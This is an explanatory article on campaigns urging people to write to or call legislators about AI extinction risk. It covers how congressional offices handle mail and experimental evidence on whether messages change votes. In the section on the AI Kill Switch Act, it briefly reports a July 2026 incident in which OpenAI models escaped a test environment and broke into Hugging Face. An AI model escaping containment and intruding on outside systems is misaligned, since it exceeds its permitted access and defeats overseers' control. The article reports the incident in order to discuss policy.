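# Contacting elected representatives about AI risk

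## What the campaigns ask people to do

Several campaign groups organise people to write to, telephone or meet their elected representatives and ask for action on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). PauseAI, a grassroots network with volunteers in multiple countries, and its American counterpart PauseAI US want governments to halt development of the most powerful systems until developers can show that they are safe. ControlAI, which campaigns mainly in Britain and the United States, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, two American non-profits, also offer tools for writing to legislators.

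These groups use "AI risk" mainly to mean that people could lose control of AI, with human extinction as the worst outcome. The ready-made letter in PauseAI's *Email Builder*, an online tool for writing to politicians, argues that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system people's complicated goals and values, so a superintelligent system might pursue some other goal and people might be unable to stop it. The letter adds that even a system that stayed under control would give its owner the means to develop new weapons, manipulate whole populations or topple governments, and that competition gives each company and country a reason not to stop alone. ControlAI's standard letter, *Write to your representative*, puts more emphasis on who is worried. It quotes a Center for AI Safety statement that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and points out that Nobel and Turing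 prize winners and the heads of leading AI companies support the statement.

A constituent is someone who lives in the area a legislator represents. Most Americans have three federal legislators, one in the House of Representatives and two in the Senate, while a British resident has one Member of Parliament (MP). Constituent contact is a letter, email, call or meeting in which a constituent tells a legislator's office what they want. It usually reaches a staffer, an employee of the office who reads and records such messages.

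PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* sets out the usual argument for why a legislator would listen. Members of Congress want to keep their seats, so they need to know what their voters think and choose issues that are popular with them. PauseAI adds that most people never call or write, let alone visit, which leaves more room for those who do. Because legislators depend on their own voters, they have a reason to prefer a constituent's letter to a stranger's. The argument doesn't show how much one letter influences a legislator.

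### Letters, calls and meetings

The quickest tools supply the text. In Britain, users of ControlAI's *Write to your MP* enter a postcode, and the site generates an email to their MP. The group's *Mail your MP* works the same way for a paper letter, which ControlAI posts. Americans enter a street address in its *Mail your Congress Members*, and the letter goes to their national representatives. ControlAI estimates in *How You Can Help* that emailing, mailing or calling takes one to three minutes. People in other countries can copy the standard letter and fill in the official's name, their own name and where they live.

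The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* is a similar form for Americans. Users can change the message before sending it, and the institute forwards any reply from the legislator's office. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* is a two-step version that looks up state as well as federal representatives, which is useful because American states have also passed AI laws.

Tools like these make it easy to send form messages, pre-written texts that many people send with little or no change. Offices tend to give those less weight than personalised messages, in which constituents write their own reasons. PauseAI's Email Builder takes more work but leaves more room for personalisation. The user picks a recipient, a main concern and an action to request, such as a debate or a meeting, and the site drafts an email. The user has to fill in the placeholders, including one for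 something to thank the recipient for. PauseAI also suggests that users read up on the recipient, explain why they took the time to write, and add recent local news about AI policy, since the template is not always up to date.

Its suggested recipients include the user's own representative, a minister who might attend the next international AI summit, and any politician who is often early to take up digital issues. An email to a minister from another part of the country is not constituent contact, so the minister has little electoral reason to listen.

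5 Calls, an American site, gives people short scripts for phoning Congress. ControlAI supplied the content of its *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* script. The caller gives a name, city and postal code, names the bill, and asks the legislator to cosponsor it, which means formally adding their name to another member's bill. The caller then gives two sentences of reasons and says thank you. The script takes about half a minute to read aloud. 5 Calls asks callers who reach voicemail to leave a full street address so that the office tallies the call.

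A meeting asks far more of people. PauseAI wrote its American guide for readers with no experience of lobbying, and it covers the process from booking to follow-up:

- **Booking.** The constituent requests a meeting through the legislator's website, by email or by phone, and rings the office if two weeks pass without an answer. PauseAI tells people to allow four to six weeks between the request and the meeting. It prefers the Washington office, even by video, to the local one, because Washington staffers handle policy while local staffers mostly help residents with individual problems.
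- **Preparation.** The constituent looks up what the legislator has said about AI, which committees they sit on, which AI bills they have cosponsored and what else they care about.
- **The half hour.** Introductions take five minutes and the problem ten, told as a story with a personal element. PauseAI's example is a parent frightened for a child's future. Five minutes go to a specific request and the last ten to questions about the legislator's views. The staffer will probably promise only to pass the request on.
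- **Afterwards.** A thank-you email goes out at once, a reminder two weeks later, and a request for another meeting after four weeks or more if there is reason for one.

PauseAI's advice on tone is not quite consistent. Its American guide encourages people to connect AI with the legislator's existing interests, such as job losses for one who cares about labour or malicious use for one who cares about national security. *Tips for effective lobbying*, PauseAI's guide for people outside the United States, warns against toning the message down. It tells people to call the situation an emergency, describe the risk as existential and ask for a pause in AI training. The sample agenda for Americans mentions existential risk, but its only request is for mandatory outside testing of AI systems, and it does not include the word "pause".

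In 2025 Encode, an American group that works on AI legislation, issued a statement against preemption, a federal law that would stop US states from making or enforcing their own rules on AI. Encode applauded a letter to Congress from 260 state lawmakers and warned about deepfake pornography and scams aimed at elderly people. The statement contains no request to the public, no template or script, and no mention of extinction. One press statement doesn't show what Encode asks of its supporters at other times, but it gives no reason to assume that Encode makes the same request as ControlAI or PauseAI.

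### General appeals and requests tied to a bill

In some of these messages, people ask a politician to take the danger seriously, and in others they ask for a specific action on a specific bill. In ControlAI's standard letter, the sender urges the official to call publicly for new laws and to help build a coalition for banning superintelligence, but doesn't name a bill. In PauseAI's email, the sender asks the recipient to work towards treaty negotiations on "compute governance", meaning control over the computing power used to train AI, with some mechanism for halting dangerous training runs.

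A general appeal makes sense if the recipient has never thought about the subject, and ControlAI believes that most politicians don't know about the extinction risk. But an office can respond sympathetically without committing to anything. If people ask a member to cosponsor a bill, they can check whether the member did, because Congress publishes the names of cosponsors. PauseAI advises people in its guide to bring a clear request to a meeting even when they have no bill to support.

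Some of these requests are very narrow. *[urgent] Americans*, an online call to action from the 2025 fight over preemption, was aimed partly at senators on the Budget Committee. Callers were to request a formal objection, called a point of order, under the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of certain budget bills. Readers from other states could also call, presenting themselves as concerned citizens. That made sense given the committee's role, but those calls did not come from constituents.

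In late 2026, American campaigners can cite two federal bills. One, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

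Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. In late October, PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, an entry on a legislation-tracking site, listed twelve cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans. Nine of them had joined that month. The entry doesn't give their reasons for joining, so it doesn't show whether phone calls contributed to the October rise.

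At the end of November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and a member would have to introduce it again, so anyone using the 5 Calls script in December has a few weeks before its bill number goes out of date. Lieu would be better placed for a second attempt, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber from January.

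In the script's background text, 5 Calls states that the bill would also make companies submit systems for mandatory testing before release. Neither Broadband Breakfast nor PRIA lists such a duty, and Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. 5 Calls also opens its case with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill's incident rules apply only outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The incident is therefore a poor example of what the bill would cover, though it may well show why a shutdown capability matters.

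The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. It covers any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled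 Congress of the time in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group worried about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary.

On 10 September, a private individual started *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a ready-made message to Congress on Resistbot. The sponsors had already announced the bill but did not unveil its text until about two weeks later. The message had 271 signers at one count.

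ControlAI supplied 5 Calls with a script for the kill switch bill, H.R. 9917, although the ban bill is much closer to what ControlAI says it wants. Under H.R. 9917, a company could continue building superintelligence as long as it kept a way to turn the system off, so a legislator could cosponsor the bill without endorsing a ban. ControlAI says it does not support policies that fail to deal with extinction risk, so presumably it regards a shutdown power as a step in the right direction.

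### Claims and counts

PauseAI US makes one of the stronger claims for contacting Congress. In one event invitation, it called this "one of the most effective things you can do" to support limits on AI. In a nearly identical invitation, it called contact only "an effective way" to support them. Both invitations cite research indicating that even a handful of letters to an office can have an impact. In its guide, PauseAI promises "massive, outsized impact" from a meeting and ranks meetings among the most effective ways to make one's voice heard, which is a more modest goal than changing AI policy and easier to reach.

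In *How to Help*, ControlAI tells individuals that "the main action you can take" is to use its automated form for contacting senators. This ranks the group's requests but gives little indication of the size of any effect. In Britain, more than 100 lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign. The group writes that they do so "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". This causal claim is hard to check because ControlAI was also briefing lawmakers directly.

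The largest published count is also ControlAI's. By June 2026, it said on its American page that it had helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. If all of them went to Congress, that would be about 365 for each of its 535 voting members over roughly a year. The number of people must be much smaller, since one American can write to three federal legislators and write again in the next campaign.

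Figures for Britain are older and less clear. According to ControlAI's email page, more than 3,000 people had contacted their MP by September 2025. By December 2025, its page for posting letters to MPs gave a figure of more than 20,000, but this counted people who had contacted "their lawmakers", which could include lawmakers in other countries. The equivalent American page gave a figure of more than 15,000 people in April 2026. The three pages count different things, so their totals don't show growth over time.

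PauseAI US works on a smaller scale and mostly by phone. On a fundraising page, it reports inspiring over a thousand calls to representatives, 500 of them against preemption. It was raising money for better software because it logged calls through a Google form and had to talk people through several steps to place a call. The total excludes callers who never filled in the form.

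## What a legislator's office does with a message

Suppose a constituent uses a campaign's website to email their member of the House of Representatives and ask them to cosponsor a bill on AI. The first person to read the email will probably be an intern or a legislative correspondent, a junior staffer who handles the mail. A House office usually has only one or two legislative correspondents, who cover every subject people write about.

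*Legislative Correspondence Management Practices* (Abernathy, 2015) gives the most detailed account of what happens to a message in a legislator's office. Claire Abernathy, a political scientist, surveyed staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014 and found that every office sets its own rules. Her sample resembled the whole House in party and seniority, but another 192 offices declined because they had a policy against answering surveys. Her figures are also more than a decade old, though the basic arrangement has lasted. Wilson (2025), a witness at a House hearing on constituent engagement in December 2025, testified that every office uses software to manage its contact with constituents.

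When Abernathy asked offices how many contacts they received in an average week with Congress in session, the most common answer was 1,000. Twenty-two offices estimated fewer than 500, and 18 estimated at least 2,000. About a third could easily get more than 2,500 in a busy week.

In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told the same December 2025 hearing that Congress receives more than 81 million communications a year, including tour requests and pleas for help. This newer figure would mean about 2,900 a week for each voting member. But Noveck gave no source, and the figure is hard to reconcile with older ones. The Congressional Management Foundation (CMF), a non-profit that advises congressional offices, counted about 109 million letters and emails to the House alone in 2004. The Congressional Institute's *Modernizing Congressional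 Communications* (2020) describes further growth, especially after the 2016 election. Most offices therefore probably get more mail now than Abernathy found, but it's unclear how much more.

### From the inbox to the database

The office first checks where the sender lives. About three-quarters of the offices in Abernathy's sample had a web form that asked for a ZIP code and turned away anyone from outside the district. Campaign tools usually ask for a full address for the same reason. About a quarter of offices recorded messages from elsewhere, but several of those offices sent no reply. Staffers complained about groups that hand over petitions or stacks of postcards without addresses. Offices don't record those, because nobody can tell which signers are constituents.

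The software logs email automatically, so nearly all offices recorded every email, including form messages. Only 79% recorded phone calls, and some staffers logged a call only if the caller needed an answer. A caller who leaves a full address, as 5 Calls advises, might therefore go uncounted in one office out of five. Fewer than one office in ten logged messages from Facebook or Twitter.

A staffer then sorts the email. The software can group messages that share most of their text, which makes a campaign easy to spot. In the House, mass mailings from advocacy groups also come in through a separate channel. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, suggests that this separation may unintentionally help offices discount the mailings.

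Almost nine in ten offices label each message by issue, but only 65% always record which side the sender took. Some labels are broader than others, so one office might give emails about superintelligence their own label while another files them under "technology" with complaints about broadband. About half of the offices note when a message is unusually personal or well written.

### The report and the reply

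Members of Congress see only a small portion of their mail, according to LegBranch's *Are some constituent communications more likely to receive high-level attention?*. Most offices rely on a mail report, a memo that summarises what has come in. Of the 102 offices that answered Abernathy's question about these reports, 67 wrote one every week, nine wrote one only when they saw a need, such as after a large campaign, and eight never wrote one.

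A weekly report can still leave the email out. Of the 84 offices that described their report to Abernathy, 14 included only overall totals, and 41 listed only the top issues, most often three or five. AI risk could easily be left off such a list. Ten emails are 1% of the mail in a week when 1,000 arrive, and some offices hear about more than a hundred issues in a week.

Only nine offices mentioned reporting the split between supporters and opponents. The true number may be higher, because an issue label such as "pro-comprehensive immigration reform" already includes the position. Of the offices that produced a report, half sent it to the member, 78% to the chief of staff, the most senior aide, and only 44% to the legislative assistants, who advise the member on particular policy areas. *Managing constituent correspondence*, a short later article by Abernathy, concluded that most offices don't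 effectively pass on what their databases contain.

Senior staffers describe a more purposeful system. Henderson and colleagues interviewed 18 of them in 2017, while Republicans were trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-care law. One chief of staff's office sorted the people who contacted it into those who wanted to keep the law, those who thought the repeal bill didn't go far enough, and those who supported the bill. The office concluded that most of the constituents who got in touch opposed the bill. Other interviewees said that staff often use tallies like this when advising the legislator how to vote.

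Both accounts could be right if offices search their databases when a big vote is coming and otherwise leave most of the contents alone. Messages about the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still in committee, would then probably go unused for now. On many issues offices hear almost nothing from constituents, and Henderson and colleagues found that staffers then often ask organised groups what they think. If nobody writes about AI, an office that needs a view on it may well get one from companies or trade associations.

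An email can also reach senior people through the reply. Offices keep a library of approved letters, and a staffer normally picks the one that fits. If none fits, someone has to research and write a new one. Legislative directors, who run an office's policy work, reviewed new letters in about 60% of the offices Abernathy studied, and members personally approved them in 42%. So the first few emails on an unfamiliar subject like AI risk may get more senior attention than they would from being counted in the mail report. Later senders will probably get the same letter.

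A reply is a poor measure of a message's influence. In *A field experiment on legislators' home styles*, Butler, Karpowitz and Pope had people send about 1,000 letters to nearly 500 state and federal legislative offices. The offices responded more to requests for help with a service than to letters about policy. An office can also log an email without answering it.

### What staffers say influences them

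In 2010 CMF asked congressional staffers how much various kinds of contact might influence a member who had not yet reached a firm decision. Abernathy reproduces the answers:

| Kind of contact | A lot of influence | Some influence |
|---|---|---|
| Visit from constituents | 46% | 51% |
| Personalised letter | 20% | 70% |
| Personalised email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Form letter | 1% | 53% |
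| Form email | 1% | 50% |

Staffers have long preferred visits and personalised messages. In an older Gallup survey of members of Congress, more than 70% said that personal letters had a great deal of influence, while less than 25% said the same of computer-generated postcards. One reason, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, is that many staffers doubt whether identical messages are legitimate. One chief of staff told Henderson and colleagues about answering a constituent who then denied ever having written, apparently having forgotten signing a form email.

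Still, half of the staffers in the CMF survey said form emails have some influence. From a large batch, an office can see that somebody in the district can get hundreds of people to act, and a cautious politician may want to know who that is.

There are good reasons to discount the high numbers in the table. CMF asked only about undecided members, and "some influence" is vague. Staffers also have a motive to say that constituents matter, since listening to them is part of the job. And a message can get an office's attention without winning its agreement. In a 1981 survey of staffers, campaign mail ranked 11th out of 96 kinds of communication for visibility in the office. Abernathy points out that later scholars wrongly cited this as a ranking of influence.

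*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of 101 senior staffers from 91 House and Senate offices, with a response rate of 9.6%. Over 80% said that constituents' opinions or communications were very or extremely important to the advice they gave. But the staffers were poor judges of what their constituents wanted. For example, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions.

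This doesn't prove that staffers ignore their mail, because people who write to Congress are not typical of the district. A staffer could read every letter and still misjudge public opinion. The researchers also asked staffers which considerations other offices had used to persuade them, on the theory that colleagues would pick arguments that work. The answers largely matched what staffers said about themselves, which is some evidence that the staffers were honest.

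Another test in the same survey suggests staffers may be less open about other influences. Half of them saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative, who might have given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their member's campaign. Staffers reported only how many items applied, so nobody had to admit to being swayed by a donor. The average was 2.84 for the first list and 3.30 for the second, which implies that about 45% had changed their perspective after talking to a donor group. The sample was small, so this estimate is very rough and the true figure could be far lower.

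### Two, 20 or 200 letters

The 2016 survey also included an experiment on constituents' letters, which Henderson and colleagues analysed in full. Each staffer imagined that the office was considering a bill and had received letters about it. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters (two, 20 or 200), whether they supported or opposed the bill, and whether their wording was very similar or very different. They also varied whether the writers called themselves constituents, employees of a large local company or members of a non-profit citizens' group.

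Staffers then rated three things from one to four: how likely they were to mention the letters to the member, how significant the letters would be in their advice, and how representative of constituents they thought the letters were. These are the average ratings:

| Letters received | Likely to mention | Significant in advice | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.08 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
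| 200 | 3.44 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Different wording | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| Similar wording | 2.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Going from two letters to 20 made a clear difference on all three questions. Going from 20 to 200 made a much smaller difference, and only the rise in the chance of a mention came close to statistical significance. Similar wording lowered scores by about half a point on the first two questions and made no difference to the third. So staffers gave near-identical letters less weight, but didn't think the people who sent them were less typical of the district.

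Similar wording lowered the chance of a mention by about as much as going from 20 letters to 200 raised it. If the two effects simply add up, 20 letters in people's own words would be about as likely to get a mention as 200 copies of a template. The survey was too small to test that combination directly.

The writers' identity mattered too. Letters from members of a citizens' group got the lowest average on every question, and more than a third of the staffers who saw them called them "not at all representative" of constituents. Letters from a company's employees did best, with 62% of staffers considering them at least somewhat representative, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents. A PauseAI member might therefore do better to introduce themselves as a local nurse or software engineer than as a member, although nobody has tested this for AI.

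I would not lean hard on the exact numbers.

Staffers were predicting how they would respond to hypothetical letters, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues had not registered their hypotheses in advance. The drop in value after the first 20 letters is still useful to know, because campaigns tend to advertise their total letter counts.

### When AI writes the letter

Legislators' offices take a personalised message seriously partly because it takes effort to write. Someone who spends half an hour writing about a bill probably cares about it and may remember it at the next election. AI weakens that inference, because a campaign can now give every supporter a differently worded letter with a personal-sounding story for no more effort than a template takes. Software that looks for shared text may not group those letters together.

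In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators to test whether they would treat AI-written emails differently. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the others. Legislators answered the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often. Current models write much better than GPT-3, so the gap may be smaller now. But the experiment measured replies, which are weak evidence of how much weight an office gives a message.

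In the short run, an AI-written letter may benefit from looking personal, but only while staffers believe that a person wrote it. If they stop believing it, they may start to discount all well-written email, including letters that people wrote themselves, and pay more attention to things that are harder to fake, such as visits and questions at public meetings. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told the December 2025 hearing that low-effort digital channels can already make messages seem less authentic to staff.

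Offices may also use AI to read the mail. Noveck recommended tools that remove identical submissions and group the rest by theme, mainly for public comments on bills and hearings. If offices used the same tools on their ordinary mail, 500 reworded versions of one argument might appear as a single theme with a count. Noveck briefly mentioned "AI-talking-to-AI" as a risk but considered it manageable.

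### Choosing between a template, a letter and a meeting

A template is still worth sending if someone has only two minutes, especially shortly before a vote, when offices are most likely to count messages for and against. It should include the bill's name and a clear request so that an intern can file it correctly. Sending the same template again a week later probably adds very little.

A constituent with half an hour can write their own letter. The first line should still give the bill and the request, and the rest can explain why the subject matters to the writer, ideally with some detail about their work or the district. Using AI to fix the grammar seems harmless, but letting it invent the reasons removes most of what makes the letter worth reading. A person with more time might do best to persuade a dozen neighbours to write their own letters too, since extra letters are most likely to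 impress an office that has heard from only one or two people.

A meeting takes weeks to arrange, but it avoids most of the steps where an email can get lost. The constituent talks directly to a staffer, who has to listen and can ask questions. A meeting is the best choice for anyone willing to prepare, particularly on a subject as unfamiliar as AI risk, because a database label captures almost none of the argument. Nobody has measured whether an hour spent on a meeting achieves more than an hour spent getting other people to write.

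## Whether messages change votes

Even if a staffer logs a message and passes it on, the legislator can still vote the other way. Finding out whether messages change votes requires comparing legislators who received them with similar legislators who didn't. Ordinary campaigns don't allow that comparison, because organisers tend to target legislators they think they can win over. In *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence, Michael Dickens found only two experiments that avoided this problem by choosing targets at random.

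Daniel Bergan, who teaches communication and public policy at Michigan State University, ran the first study in New Hampshire and the second in Michigan with his colleague Richard Cole. In *Contacting your legislator?*, Bergan (2023) concluded that emails and calls to state legislators are "more consequential than many people realize".

### Emails in New Hampshire

For the first experiment, published in 2009, Bergan worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly split 120 state legislators into two groups. The coalition then used email software to ask supporters to write only to legislators in one group, who got about three emails each. On two pivotal votes, support for the coalition's position was about 20 percentage points higher in that group than in the other.

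*Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), a guide to this research for campaigners, describes the 120 as the state's legislators. New Hampshire has 424, so the trial covered fewer than a third.

The result was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to estimate the effect precisely. If Bergan split the 120 evenly and about half of them would have supported the coalition anyway, the margin of error is roughly 18 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from two points to 38. Adjusting for party and past votes would narrow the range somewhat. The 20-point estimate may also be too high, because small trials can detect only large effects and those that reach significance tend to overstate them.

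Later evidence from the same state, on a different channel, is less encouraging. New Hampshire lets residents register an opinion on a bill online before a hearing. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* compared this testimony with how representatives voted and concluded that it may not have much impact. Citizens Count staff had also heard legislators say that their colleagues disregard online submissions. The comparison was not an experiment, and testimony sent to a committee is easier to ignore than an email from a voter in the legislator's own district.

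### Phone calls in Michigan

In 2011 Michigan's legislature was considering a bill to make every school district adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly divided the 148 legislators into a control group, who would get no calls from the campaign, and three groups whose members would each get 22, 33 or 65 calls, depending on the group. To make the groups more alike, they first sorted the legislators by chamber, party, earlier votes on bullying and several other traits.

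A consulting firm then phoned constituents over two weeks, read them a short description of the bill, and offered to connect them to their legislator for free. Those who agreed only had to give their name and urge a yes vote. In the final vote, legislators in the three groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than legislators in the control group. If three-quarters of the legislators were assigned to get calls, that is about 13 extra votes.

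Most of these callers had presumably not planned to contact anyone that day, and they had almost no preparation. This is encouraging for campaigns that give people a half-minute phone script, as ControlAI does through 5 Calls. After the New Hampshire trial, Bergan had suggested that phone calls might work better than emails. The Michigan estimate was lower, at 12 points compared with 20 in New Hampshire, but the samples are too small for that difference to mean much.

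The effect didn't grow with the number of calls. Dickens notes that it was weakest in the 65-call group, though the difference was well within chance and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from extra calls. Bergan suspects that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most subjects that even a handful of calls stands out. Similarly, when Henderson and colleagues asked congressional staffers about hypothetical letters, going from 20 to 200 made little difference.

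Bergan and Cole also tested whether legislators' responses varied with ten characteristics, including ideology, gender and the closeness of the last election. Only party seemed to matter, and that result was no longer significant once they corrected for running ten tests. With 148 legislators, though, they could easily have missed a real difference, so their results don't show that a legislator in a safe seat is as persuadable as one who nearly lost.

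### Telling legislators what voters think

If messages work by informing legislators about public opinion, an opinion poll should work too, with far less effort from the public. Two teams have tested this and got very different results.

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion.

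Legislators who saw the poll results may have told colleagues who hadn't. Both groups would then have been responding to the poll, and comparing them would understate its effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data and at first estimated that the total effect was twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. In 2016 he corrected a coding error that had made all the legislators look equally close to one another ideologically. After the correction, there was too little evidence to say that information had spread, so the doubled estimate no longer holds, though Butler and Nickerson's original finding is unaffected. Information could also have spread in Michigan, where a legislator who received calls might have mentioned them to a colleague in the control group.

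Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, were much less successful. They invited 2,346 state legislators to look at an online dashboard of opinion in their districts. In their first study 11% did so, and in the second only 2.3%, despite extensive efforts to reach them. The legislators who looked were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. Kalla and Porter measured perceptions, not votes, so their result doesn't directly contradict the one from New Mexico. Butler and Nickerson's poll also concerned decisions that legislators were about to make, which gave them an obvious reason to read it.

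Phone calls differ from polls in ways that probably matter. Legislators receive calls without having to look for them, and callers have made at least some effort, whereas a poll includes people who have barely thought about the question. But callers are a skewed sample. A campaign's calls all push a legislator in one direction whatever the district wants, while the poll results in New Mexico could push either way, depending on the district's opinion. Bergan and Cole say they don't regard such contacts as an unbiased picture of constituents' preferences.

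The source of the information also matters. *Limits of Lobbying*, a separate set of state experiments, found that the same policy expertise influenced legislators when a legislative staffer provided it but not when a lobbyist did.

A campaign on AI can't assume that a favourable national poll will substitute for constituent contact, or that a legislator who gets 50 calls about superintelligence has learned what the district thinks.

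### From a statehouse to Congress

Nobody has run an experiment like Bergan's on Congress, and there are good reasons to expect smaller effects there. The most obvious is that members of Congress have far more constituents than state legislators. A New Hampshire representative has about 3,000, so three emails amount to one per thousand people. A US House member has about 760,000, so the same rate would require 760 emails. Michigan's state representatives have roughly 90,000 constituents each, so 22 calls to one of them are equivalent, per constituent, to about 185 calls to a US House member.

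Whether a legislator notices a few messages may depend more on how much other mail arrives than on population. Dickens could find no figures on mail volume for state legislators. In a congressional office that gets 1,000 messages a week, three emails would go unnoticed.

Each experiment also covered a single bill on a fairly low-profile subject. Anti-bullying policy got little media coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it, although some Republicans saw the bill as a way to promote gay rights and at least one conservative Christian group opposed it. Bergan expects constituent contact to have less effect on issues that are better known and more polarised. On a major bill, a member of Congress usually knows how their party wants them to vote, and a few calls are unlikely to outweigh that.

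The AI Kill Switch Act is more like the Michigan anti-bullying bill than a vote on health care or abortion would be, because it has sponsors from both parties and many members have probably not settled their views on it. But AI companies have far more money to spend on opposing a bill than critics of the anti-bullying policy did.

Bergan measured votes that took place, but most bills in Congress never reach a vote. Someone who calls about the AI Kill Switch Act today is asking a member to cosponsor it or help get it out of committee. A member gives up little by cosponsoring a bill, so calls might influence that decision more than a final vote. They might also influence it less, since no deadline forces the member to decide. There are no experiments on either kind of request.

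Studies without random assignment don't settle whether messages change votes. Dickens cites a 2021 review of research on whether politicians follow public opinion or the preferences of elites and interest groups. The answers varied greatly with the method. Even a clear answer wouldn't show whether writing to politicians makes them follow public opinion more closely.

### How many messages it takes to change an outcome

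Changing some votes is not the same as changing the result. Dickens tried to estimate how many messages it would take to do the latter, using three quantities:

1. how much one message shifts a legislator's chance of voting the desired way;
2. the number of legislators;
3. the chance that a one-point shift in the chamber's vote changes the outcome.

Dickens describes the calculation as multiplying all three, but the second step has to be a division, because one message moves the overall vote less in a larger chamber. To use the Michigan figures, suppose 22 calls to each of 148 legislators, or 3,256 calls, raise support by 12 points. One call then raises it by about 0.004 points. If a one-point shift changes the outcome 1.6% of the time, changing one outcome takes about 17,000 calls on average.

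That matches Dickens's median for Michigan, but the 1.6% here comes from working backwards. Dickens estimated the third quantity from congressional voting records and deliberately assumed a smaller effect per message than the experiments had found.

The third quantity matters a great deal because most votes aren't close. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire’s Smoke-Free Law is…* gives an example. The state Senate rejected a smoke-free bill by 12 votes to 11, so a single senator could have reversed the result. A year later, after voters had replaced three of the opponents, the Senate passed a bill by 17 to 7 and the House followed by 224 to 117. Opponents would have had to turn 54 supporters to defeat it in the House, and a campaign that moved 12% of the House would have changed only about 41 votes.

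To get from Michigan to Congress, Dickens scaled the estimate up for population and then doubled it, on the grounds that Congress attracts more attention and probably more messages per person. The results were:

| Legislature | Messages per changed outcome (median) | Mean | 90% interval | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | 15,000 | 6,200 to 130,000 | $440,000 |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | 1.9 million | 810,000 to 17 million | $58 million |

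The Congress figure is about 130 times the Michigan figure, a larger jump than that description implies. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, and doubling that gives a factor of 68, which would put the Congress figure nearer 1.2 million. The discrepancy is not very important given an interval of 810,000 to 17 million, but it shows how rough the central figure is.

The costs are mainly the value of volunteers' time. Dickens assumed that everyone writes their own letter and that the writers, like many of the post's readers, earn more than average. A form message takes about a tenth of the time but probably has less effect. The New Hampshire emails were probably mostly form messages, although Bergan didn't specify this in the paper. Dickens would pay $58 million for a federal version of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on AI safety, but is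 only weakly to moderately confident that messaging campaigns are good value.

ControlAI says it has helped Americans send 195,000 messages. If all of them had concerned one federal bill with a vote coming up, the mean estimate would give them about a 10% chance of changing the result (195,000 divided by 1.9 million), and the ends of the interval would give about 1% and 24%. Even a few per cent would be impressive for a volunteer campaign on an important bill.

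I think 10% is more likely to be too high than too low. Dickens warns that the model only applies to campaigns of normal size, and it assumes each message adds as much as the one before. But in Michigan, 65 calls had no more effect than 22. ControlAI's roughly 365 messages per voting member are about twice the 185 that would match Michigan's smallest group. If the effect levels off in the same way in Congress, many of those messages would have added little.

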